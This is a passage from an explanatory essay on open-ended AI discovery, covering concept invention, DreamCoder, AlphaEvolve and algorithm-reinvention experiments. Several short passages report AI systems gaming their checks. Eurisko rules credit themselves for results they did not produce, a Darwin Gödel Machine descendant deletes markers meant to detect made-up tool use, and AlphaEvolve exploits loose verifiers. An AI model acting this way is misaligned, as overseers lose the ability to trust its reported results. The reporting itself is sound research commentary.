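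- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later product T′ is harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more products always helps, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. The observer soon learns the odds of each pixel being bright, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the observer sees plenty of novelty but can't learn, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. A program that designs ever better aircraft could be both novel and learnable for an engineering student. It wouldn't be learnable for a mouse, which can't understand the principles, or novel for an alien who already knows them all.

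The definition doesn't mention usefulness, which matters only through the observer's choice of what to predict. A program that varied nothing but the paint on its aircraft might therefore count as open-ended for an observer who cared about paint.

The definition also allows a system to be open-ended for a while. AdA, a game-playing agent that trained on 25 billion variants of simulated tasks, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended too, though only at Go. They say a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended, because an observer who had learned to model the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They accept that retraining the model, or giving it new material in its context window, weakens this argument. The argument therefore applies much better to a bare model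 than to an agent that can run experiments and read the results.

Much of this thinking comes from research on artificial evolution, particularly by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. They argue that the route to an ambitious goal often runs through stepping stones that don't resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks like progress will throw them away. POET, a system that Stanley and Lehman helped to build, trains many agents on many simulated terrains and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. Some of these agents learn to cross terrains that agents trained directly on them never master. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps for a similar reason.

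POET stops producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow. More searching wouldn't help, because the designers limited the possible terrains when they chose how to describe them.

### Searching a space and changing it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory creativity, which moves through a space of possible solutions, from transformational creativity, which alters or drops some of the rules that define the space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of exploration. The move astonished professionals, but the rules of Go had always allowed it. Non-Euclidean geometry was transformational because mathematicians had to give up Euclid's rule about parallel lines to develop it.

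The boundary is less firm than these examples suggest. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) points out that changing the rules can also be seen as exploring a larger space, in which each point is a set of rules. Any program a coding agent could write is already a possible string of Python, so in that sense the agent never leaves its space.

A search space can contain a solution that no practical search would find. A new concept can make such a solution practical to find, and researchers can measure this effect.

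### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) build their account of open-ended innovation on this idea. They see two gaps between current AI systems and open-ended ones.

The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them for reuse, rather than recombining human concepts. Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They doubt that any current system would invent the concept of number and keep using it.

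The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the judgement is just slow. A drug may take years to test, but researchers know what success would look like. Judging a concept is harder when its value lies in questions that nobody can yet ask. Physicists adopted entropy, for example, for reasons other than improving a score they were already tracking.

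Cao and Yang also propose two conditions a worthwhile new concept should meet. For each task f, let before(f) be the length of the shortest solution the system can find within a fixed search budget without the concept, and let after(f) be the length of the shortest solution it can find within the same budget once it has the concept. If the system finds no solution, the length is infinite.

- Compression: the length of the concept's definition, plus the sum of after(f) over all tasks, is less than the sum of before(f).
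- Feasibility: some tasks go from an infinite length to a finite one.

Suppose ten tasks need 50 lines of code each, or 500 in total. A new concept takes 40 lines to define and cuts each task to 20 lines, so the new total is 40 + 10 × 20 = 240. The saving depends on reuse, because a single task would take 60 lines with the concept and 50 without it. Suppose also that an eleventh task would take 150 lines without the concept, too many for the search to find, but only 30 with it. The concept makes this task solvable and therefore meets both conditions.

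The compression condition has a flaw, however. Before the concept was added, the system could find no solution to the eleventh task, so that task's length was infinite, and so was the total for all eleven. Suppose somebody stores the 150-line answer to the eleventh task and calls it a concept. The other ten tasks still take 500 lines, and calling up the stored answer takes one, so the new total is 150 + 500 + 1 = 651 lines. Because any finite total is less than infinity, the memorised answer passes both conditions, even though the compression condition is meant to exclude it.

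The test is informative only if it is limited to tasks that the system can solve both before and after the concept is added. On the original ten tasks, the real concept passes because it reduces the total from 500 lines to 240, and the memorised answer fails because it raises the total to 650. Without this limit, a single task that stayed unsolvable would make both totals infinite, and every concept would fail. Tasks that the system could solve before but not afterwards need a separate count. The system can lose tasks this way because a bigger vocabulary gives the search more to try at every step.

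### DreamCoder's library of concepts

At least one system has formed concepts that serve this purpose. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that repeats three phases to learn to write small programs from examples of what they should do.

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks it has.
2. In the first phase of "sleep", it rewrites its solutions to expose the parts they share. It adds a shared part to its library of functions if that shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
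3. In the second, it makes up random programs from the library and trains a neural network on them, along with its earlier solutions, to guess which functions a new task will need.

On tasks involving lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to build one that finds the largest number, and then one that finds the nth largest. With this last function, it could sort a list in five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

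A simplified calculation shows why shorter programs help so much. With 10 functions to choose from at every step, there are 10³² possible programs of 32 steps. Adding 20 functions to the library raises the choice to 30 at every step, but if the program then needs only five steps, there are about 24 million possibilities.

The library also helped on problems outside the training set. DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the text-editing problems in a programming competition before learning and 79.6% after. In another test, it started with arithmetic and a few functions for handling lists, and was given numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It learned the basics of vector algebra, then a general form of the inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electric force, and eventually recovered 93% of the laws and identities.

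DreamCoder can close part of the vocabulary gap in a narrow domain. It doesn't address the verifier gap, because people supplied the tasks, the starting functions and the examples used to check each answer. In the physics test, people also chose the quantities in the data, and choosing them is often a large part of discovering a law.

A system can also build a library without learning any useful concepts. LEGO-Prover used language models to write mathematical proofs and stored lemmas (small proven results) for later. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs by the version that ran on GPT-4o mini. None of the 583 stored lemmas it had been shown appeared word for word in more than one proof, and there was no sign that it reused lemmas in modified form. LEGO-Prover had seemed better than a simpler method with no library, but each attempt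 used at least about six times as much computing power, and the advantage vanished when both had the same budget. Those models are old now, and newer ones may make better use of a library. Tests of newer models would still need to check for reuse and compare methods with equal computing power.

### A ladder of autonomy

Cao and Yang sort AI systems into four levels, according to whether a system can change its concepts and its standard of success.

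| Level | Concepts | Standard of success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fixed | People judge the answer, and the system has no loop for improving it | Ordinary chatbots, simple tool-using agents |
| L1 | Fixed | A fixed test, which the system uses to improve its attempts | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, coding agents with test suites |
| L2 | The system adds some of its own within a domain that people set | Still supplied from outside | DreamCoder, "AI co-scientist" systems |
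| L3 | The system invents, keeps and reuses concepts across domains | The system creates and revises its own | None |

Cao and Yang write that "the top rung is empty". They made this judgement in July 2026, before the latest mathematical results from AI systems. It doesn't rest on measurements, since they don't calculate compression or feasibility for the systems they place, and they describe their framework as mainly diagnostic and conceptual. L2 in particular is a mixed group. DreamCoder demonstrably builds functions that it later uses, while a co-scientist system may qualify just by searching through many research ideas.

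Open-ended innovation has no established measure. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished mathematical problems, offers no concrete proposal for measuring whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls testing for transformational creativity an open problem that may have no solution.

The requirements for L3 are also so strict that many human inventors would not meet them. In the 1950s, mathematicians wanted to know when two idealised random processes, such as endless series of coin tosses or dice rolls, were essentially the same. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai made progress by adapting entropy, a concept from physics. In 1970, Donald Ornstein proved that two such processes are equivalent exactly when their entropies match. Gangloff (2026), who tells this story in *Assessing LLMs'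 mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, concedes that every new definition is built from existing ones at some level. Kolmogorov had help with both the vocabulary and the verification. Cao and Yang say that human science partly deals with the verifier gap by having many people pursue ideas whose value only becomes clear later. It would be fairer to compare a single AI system with a single scientist, or a large population of agents with a research community.

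Some systems are hard to place on the ladder. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave their system data on spheres, doughnut shapes and other surfaces divided into triangles. One agent proposed formulas, and another tried to stop it from reaching a provable one by changing which surfaces it received. The system found a link between two ways of calculating the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a surface's shape, without being given either formula. One formula is vertices minus edges plus faces, and the other comes from homology, the algebraic study of holes.

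However, both formulas are short sums and differences of quantities that the researchers had chosen for the system to combine. A similar problem undermined the Automated Mathematician, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that found mathematical concepts by changing small programs. Lenat later concluded that much of its apparent inventiveness came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. Aggarwal's system looks like a good example of L2.

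Researchers have also made some progress on the verifier gap. Cao and Yang object to fixed standards but treat the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a partial exception, since its judges evolve along with its agents. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents a system that writes its own measures of which mathematical concepts are interesting. These worked better than measures written by people, but the tests covered only elementary number theory and finite fields, which mathematicians know very well. Recognising a good concept in an unfamiliar field could be much harder.

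### What would count as L3

Gangloff's rule of thumb is that a real new concept tends to be short, get reused, and make it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before. Together with Cao and Yang's conditions, this describes fairly specifically what an L3 system would do.

An agent doing broad research, with nobody pointing it to a particular gap, would notice that several of its problems were hard in the same way. It would introduce a short definition found in neither its training data nor its harness, save it, and use it to solve problems in at least two fields that it couldn't solve before on the same budget. Without the definition, it would again be unable to solve them. The agent would have decided to keep the definition by a standard it had worked out itself, before anyone rewarded it for doing so, and independent experts would later find the definition worth using.

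The experts are necessary because a system that sets its own standard can always choose one it meets. Eurisko, Lenat's successor to the Automated Mathematician, could revise its own rules of thumb, including those for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of these rules came to assign themselves credit for results they hadn't produced. The Darwin Gödel Machine descendant that deleted the markers for detecting made-up tool use did much the same thing. The number of concepts the agent kept would also matter. If it saved 10,000 definitions and three turned out to be valuable, it may have been lucky, whereas three out of ten would suggest good judgement.

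It could take years to establish whether a new concept is valuable, because its value shows only in what people or machines later do with it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests a quicker experiment. Researchers would train communities of AI agents only on mathematics from before some date, then compare the concepts the agents form with those that people formed afterwards. Historians already know which of the human concepts proved valuable. But the experiment would provide weaker evidence than a new concept would, because researchers who know the answer can easily give it away in their choice of problems. It might also undervalue a good concept that human mathematicians never thought of.

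## Finding new algorithms by automated search

A new algorithm for a known problem is much easier to judge than a new concept, because a computer can often run it and measure the result. Google DeepMind built two systems on this principle, FunSearch in 2023 and its more general successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both are at level L1 of Cao and Yang's ladder, since people decide what counts as success, but they have found previously unknown algorithms and mathematical objects.

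*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that runs after the user supplies a program that solves the problem, even if badly, and a verifier that scores any program.

1. The system picks a stored program to improve, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, a description of the problem, and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes an edit, written as a piece of code to find and the code to replace it with.
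4. The verifier runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program with its score, so that later prompts can include it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs a loop similar to AlphaEvolve's, but its evolving programs also write the edits, whereas those in AlphaEvolve only solve the user's problem.

A typical run repeats the loop hundreds or thousands of times. If the system always improved its current best program, the database would soon fill with near-copies. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve avoids this by keeping several populations, called islands, that explore in different directions and occasionally exchange good programs.

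FunSearch could evolve only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from a small model. It still found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands of samples.

### What the language model adds

Random mutation works badly on code. A program of 1,000 characters has about 94,000 variants that differ in one character, and nearly all crash or do nothing useful. Good edits usually change several things at once. In one run, the model replaced the standard optimiser Adam with a variant, AdamW, and passed it an extra setting. Random typing would almost never produce that edit, but a model trained on a lot of machine-learning code can write it in one go.

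Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give another reason to search among programs. Suppose you want a network with as many connections as possible but no triangles. If you add or remove one connection at a time, you will probably get stuck at a messy network that no small change improves. The best networks often have a regular structure that a short program can describe, so a search among programs is more likely to find them.

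Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with checking a network, so for most mathematical problems the model writes a search program instead of an answer. The verifier runs that program for perhaps 100 seconds to try to improve on the best answer so far, then scores the result. One call to the model can then start a search through millions of candidates.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models, which wasn't true of FunSearch. Georgiev and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.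 Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

These experiments compare one model with another, so they don't show how well AlphaEvolve would do with a simpler source of edits. The matrix example below suggests that a simpler source is enough for some problems.

Training also makes a model's ideas predictable. *MetaMuse* (Ma, Liang et al., 2025) asked three models for new ways to choose which item a cache (a small, fast memory) should drop when it needs room for another. The 1,200 answers clustered around textbook rules, such as dropping the item unused for the longest time. When the models had to modify earlier answers, as models do in AlphaEvolve, they mostly adjusted the formula for scoring items and ignored other parts of the design, such as the data structures.

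Their system, MetaMuse, forces variety by starting each idea from four dictionary words. The word "flower" might suggest a ring of petals, and from there a circular buffer. MetaMuse produced up to 35.76% fewer cache misses (requests for something the cache has dropped) than rules designed by people, and up to 9.89% fewer than other systems based on language models. Both figures are the largest gains in a set of comparisons, so typical gains were smaller. The result suggests that random mutation can still help if it acts on ideas rather than characters.

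### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

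Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to its own parts. To multiply two large matrices, you cut each into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, multiply blocks 48 times, and treat each of those multiplications the same way. If n is the number of rows and a power of 4, the total number of multiplications is:

48^(log₄ n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.7925

With 49 multiplications instead of 48, the exponent is 2.8074. For matrices with 4,096 rows, which take six levels of division into smaller blocks, the usual method needs 68.7 billion multiplications, Strassen's needs 13.8 billion, and the newer method needs 12.2 billion, about 12% fewer than Strassen's. The saving grows with the size of the matrix.

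The practical benefit is much smaller because the newer method needs more additions, so the result is mainly of mathematical interest. One version from 2026 takes about 9.875n^2.7925 operations if applied all the way down to single numbers. Strassen's method takes about 7n^2.8074, so the newer one uses fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 11 billion rows. Another version lowers the 9.875 to 7, but it has to convert the matrices first, which adds work.

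AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by editing a program that searches for such methods. Mathematicians can write matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, and a method with 48 multiplications is a way to write that table as a sum of 48 simple terms. Finding one means choosing 2,304 complex numbers that satisfy 4,096 equations. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The verifier ran each edited version from several random starts and scored it by the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached them. The verifier also rounded the numbers to whole or half values to make sure the solution was exact.

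Fifteen edits turned the standard program into one that could find a solution with 48 terms. They changed the optimiser, added random noise, and rewarded numbers close to integers or half-integers. Novikov and colleagues describe several of these ideas as original, although adding noise to escape a poor solution is a familiar technique in machine learning.

They also say that AlphaEvolve was the first method to find an algorithm that multiplies complex matrices using 48 multiplications, and that improving on 49 had been an open problem for 56 years. Other results qualify this claim.

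- AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0.
- People knew of methods with fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but those methods don't work on blocks and so can't be applied recursively.
- Igor Kaporin published a similar result for complex numbers in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's, in a paper on solving the equations by nonlinear least squares.

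Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit Kaporin in a footnote in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They also improved AlphaEvolve's result by finding a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes several ordinary ones, so keeping the complex numbers would cancel the saving for ordinary matrices. Their version works with any numbers that you can halve. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), they give a variant that loses less accuracy to rounding. In the July 2026 versions of both papers, the lowest multiplication counts are still 48 in general and 47 for arithmetic with 0 and 1.

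AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix, but only matched the record of 93 multiplications for 5×5. Much of its competition comes from flip graphs, a search method that doesn't use a language model. It starts with a working scheme and repeatedly applies a flip, which rewrites some of the terms without changing their sum, until it can remove a term. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) recounts how flip graphs beat AlphaTensor's 5×5 record and then improved it again. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports better schemes for 79 sizes, from searches that ran partly on a laptop. Random changes work well because every flip keeps the scheme correct. However, somebody had to invent the flip, whereas AlphaEvolve can start on a new problem without a specially designed move.

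### Trials at Google and in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on parts of Google's computing systems. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres and a simpler equivalent of a circuit in Google's AI chips. It sped up attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, and the matrix multiplications used in training. Google runs all of these constantly, so even a small saving adds up.

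AlphaEvolve sped up the training of models including the one it runs on, which is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement. As with Anthropic's faster training code, this lowered the cost of training without making the model more capable.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then ran a larger trial on 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases and improved several, but it fell short of the published bounds on some problems. They concede that specialists using conventional methods could probably have found some of the improvements. The advantage was speed, since a problem took no more than a few hours to set up on average.

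One success concerned Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, which wraps around at the edges, and look for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. For primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most this many points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

When p is 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The best published bound already had the same two leading terms, so only the small remainder improved. Georgiev and colleagues also passed a Kakeya construction to two other Google systems. Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

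AlphaEvolve did worse on a two-dimensional problem about Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets. Without any hints, it fell well short of a known construction. When the researchers ran it again and told it only that a set of the known construction's size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually matched that construction. Researchers can't reliably give such a hint for an open problem, because they don't know what size is possible.

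AlphaEvolve also did much better when the user was an expert in the particular problem. Georgiev and colleagues found that it tends to make as much use as it can of the advice in its prompt while keeping to the gist of it. The 67 results therefore reflect the combined work of very good mathematicians and a search program, and AlphaEvolve would probably have done less well unaided.

### Newer systems

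DeepMind hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, so other groups have built their own versions. OpenEvolve is an open reimplementation, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a system based on it to the problem of packing ones into a matrix without creating a forbidden pattern. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting edits that barely differ from earlier ones before the verifier runs them.

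*AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that filters ideas instead of code. A small model, trained on reviews of 24,445 machine-learning papers, predicts which ideas reviewers would like, and the system writes code only for ideas that pass. The model judged 72% of 100 newer papers correctly, compared with 65% for human researchers. But in one test, 43 of the 151 ideas it rejected led to programs that ran successfully.

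AlphaResearch beat the human record on two of eight problems, both of them versions of the same circle-packing puzzle. Its results can be compared with AlphaEvolve's on four of the eight problems, including those two.

| Problem | Better score | Human record | AlphaEvolve | AlphaResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.6358 | 2.636 |
| Packing 32 circles | Higher | 2.936 | 2.937 | 2.939 |
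| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.89 | 12.889 | 12.92 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.458 | 1.4557 | 1.546 |

Yu and colleagues count the 26-circle result as a win over AlphaEvolve, whose score they give as 2.635. But AlphaEvolve's own figure is 2.6358, which also rounds to 2.636. AlphaEvolve did better on the distance ratio and clearly better on the autocorrelation inequality. AlphaResearch, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all failed to make any improvement on two of the other problems. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models still struggle to discover better algorithms, but the failure is much less surprising given that the starting programs already equalled the human records.

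*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With matched budgets, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. Such rankings deserve some caution because a record comes from a system's best run and doesn't show how often the system reaches that result. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) is about rethinking how researchers evaluate this kind of search.

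Some newer systems change parts of the process that AlphaEvolve keeps fixed. TTT-Discover trains the model's weights on the problem during the search. *AgentDiscover* (October 2026) lets an agent run the search itself instead of proposing edits inside a loop that people designed. The agent stores its ideas in a database that records which candidate came from which, so a new agent can look up what earlier ones tried. An external verifier still scores the results.

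### The limits of a supplied verifier

Replacing the loop with an agent doesn't help when candidate solutions are slow or difficult to check. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, but they exclude tasks that need manual experiments. If each candidate needed a month in a laboratory, testing 1,000 of them one after another would take 83 years. Mathematical proofs pose a similar difficulty. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify the result.

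Even when a verifier is possible, writing a good one can be hard. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A verifier that counts the touching pairs gives the same score to two cylinders that almost touch and two that are far apart, so the score doesn't improve as the cylinders get closer. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, faster, with a score based on the distances between cylinders. They needed only hours to set up most problems, but mathematical problems usually come with a precise goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

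Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in its verifiers. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the verifier checked only a limited number of points. A function can pass that test and still dip below zero between the points. Mathematicians could spot these false answers by inspecting them, but that would be harder if the verifier were assessing something less precise, such as the quality of a research idea.

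AlphaEvolve can also improve a known limit without adding much understanding of the problem. One of its problems is to find the value of a constant in an inequality about functions. Mathematicians had shown that the constant lies between 1.28 and about 1.5099. AlphaEvolve found a better example function that lowered the upper limit to 1.5053, closing about 2% of the gap. Raising the lower limit would take an argument that covers every possible function, which a search for examples can't supply. The search programs that produce such examples are also often hard to interpret.

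People have sometimes extracted an idea from the results anyway. AlphaEvolve's first construction for Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them by hand with simpler surfaces and some arguments from probability, and the resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known. Tao wrote it up in a separate paper. Dumas and colleagues likewise produced their version of the 48-multiplication method by starting from AlphaEvolve's numbers and working out how to make them more useful.

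These results deserve credit even though people framed the problems. A lot of good human work also improves a known number by combining known ideas, and the circle-packing record that AlphaEvolve beat was itself a small improvement of this kind. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and is best at results that were already within reach but would have taken people too much time. Most working mathematicians would be happy to have a steady supply of such results.

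Strassen also worked within a fixed frame, counting multiplications in a well-known problem. But his result raised a new question, how low the exponent could go, which mathematicians have worked on ever since. AlphaEvolve can help answer that question once somebody has turned it into a verifier, but nothing in its loop would produce such a question.

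## Tests of whether models can invent what they were not taught

Any recent language model can write out Dijkstra's algorithm, a method from the 1950s for finding the shortest routes through a network. But its training data explains the algorithm many times, so this doesn't show that the model could have invented it. Most well-understood inventions are poor tests for the same reason. To test for invention, researchers have to remove the knowledge or choose something that the training data never contained.

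### Making a model forget

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to remove models' knowledge of specific algorithms. Training a new model on data that never mentions an algorithm would be cleaner but far too expensive, so they used unlearning, which is further training to suppress particular knowledge. They chose 20 classic algorithms and three open-weight models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking (which reasons at length before answering), Qwen3-4B-Instruct (which doesn't) and Gemma-4-12B. Each round of unlearning removed one algorithm from one model.

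Unlearning began with fine-tuning on about 3,000 answers in which the model didn't recognise the algorithm. To get such answers in the model's own style, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name with a random string, recorded the model's reply, and then restored the real name. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model judging answers to a few dozen questions about the algorithm. Only readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm earned a reward. Ordinary coding and mathematics examples in the training mix helped preserve the model's other skills.

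The unlearned model then received a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm, with a limit on how fast the running time could grow. It had up to 20 rounds to run Python code and submit solutions. After each failed submission, a verifier running on the same unlearned model explained what had gone wrong. A solution counted if it passed the tests in time and a human reviewer agreed that it was valid. The reviewers rejected one program that passed the tests by checking 64 fixed positions for a list's majority item, because it would fail on some arrangements of the list.

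Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels. The table shows success rates without hints, before and after unlearning.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman coding (compressing data) | 100% → 93.8% | 83.6% → 0% | 94.5% → 99.2% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 100% → 55.5% | 2.3% → 8.6% | 52.3% → 88.3% |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 100% → 37.5% | 98.4% → 1.6% | 98.4% → 37.5% |
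| Majority vote (finding a majority item) | 96.1% → 0% | 63.3% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searching text) | 100% → 0% | 93.8% → 0% | 89.1% → 0% |
| Strassen (multiplying matrices) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 60.9% → 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 80.7% → 30.1% | 38.0% → 6.6% | 80.3% → 35.2% |

The models never recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. Difficulty explains much of this pattern. A competitive programming website rates problems that use 18 of the 20, and the models recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms at least once but none of the 6 harder ones. The one easier algorithm they missed is majority vote, which is hard to think of but takes only a few lines of code. The program keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches, subtracts one when it doesn't, and changes the candidate when the counter reaches zero.

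Dijkstra's algorithm is a more natural idea. It repeatedly goes to the point nearest to the start that it hasn't dealt with and checks whether passing through that point shortens the route to its neighbours. In one run, Qwen3-4B-Thinking began with a program that treated every connection as equally long, then submitted an older method that was too slow. In the fourth round, it worked out that it could scan the remaining points for the nearest one, and the solution passed. In another run, it was still submitting the slow method in round 20 and suggested that the time limit might be a mistake.

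Strassen's method is harder to reach by small steps, because it needs seven products that look meaningless individually but give the right answer when combined. The task even stated the required growth rate, n^(log₂ 7), which more or less reveals the number of multiplications, a clue Strassen did not have. But only Gemma's score of zero shows that unlearning removed an ability, since neither Qwen model could do the task beforehand.

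The successes with Dijkstra's algorithm are also less impressive than they look. Unlearning worked worst on this algorithm in all three models, and they still revealed it in 18% to 28% of their answers to test questions. Gemma did better after unlearning than before, so the original model must often have failed for some reason other than not knowing the algorithm.

### Hints, feedback and forbidden names

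A general hint, such as to split the matrices into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications, raised the average recovery rates to only 38.8%, 13.3% and 40.5%. Step-by-step instructions raised them to 72.5%, 46.6% and 73.2%, close to the original models' rates without hints. Gemma's recovery rate on Strassen's method rose from 0% to 88.3% when the instructions listed all seven products. The unlearned models could clearly still program, and they failed mostly because they lacked the idea behind the algorithm.

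Without feedback from the verifier, the models' answers got shorter from round to round and explored fewer approaches, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". By round 10, one model was treating the task's time requirement as incorrect and kept submitting a program that had already failed. Feedback from the verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average recovery rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. But the model recovered the same number of algorithms, 10 of the 20, in all three conditions. Feedback made it more reliable at recovering algorithms it could already find, but starting again seemed a better way to find new ones.

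A milder experiment left the weights alone and stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names. The blocking took several rounds, because models that couldn't write "Dijkstra" wrote "Dijsktra" or "DJikstra" instead. It reduced average success by 18 to 31 percentage points across four models, including larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Some of the loss may be a side effect, because the blocked fragments also occur in ordinary words, and scores on general coding and mathematics tests fell by about 4 and 6 points. The larger models still solved each of the 20 problems at least some of the time. Because the models still contained knowledge of the algorithms, the results show how much they rely on names to retrieve it, but provide little evidence about whether they could invent the algorithms.

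### How much the failures prove

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on a model's ability to invent these algorithms, because any leftover memory would help the model. But unlearning also did other damage, which makes this limit unreliable. Gemma's average score on a competition mathematics test fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and the version that had unlearned one text-compression algorithm scored 45.6%.

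The reward may also have discouraged the models from reinventing an algorithm, not just from remembering it. The instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm required the judge to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly described the method, even if the answer presented it as a new derivation. The researchers kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data to limit the damage. The step-by-step results show that the models could still write the algorithms when told how, but not whether they had learned to avoid proposing them.

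The number of trials matters too. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing all 128 trials. An inventor needs to succeed only once, and a search like AlphaEvolve's can make many more than 128 attempts.

The study's biggest limit is that its unlearning experiments stop at 12 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Frontier systems have solved open problems whose answers they couldn't have read. The study is decent evidence that small models that perform well on familiar algorithms are often recalling them, but it doesn't directly test what the largest models can invent.

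### Training that stops before the discovery

In principle, a model trained only on old text can't have memorised later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

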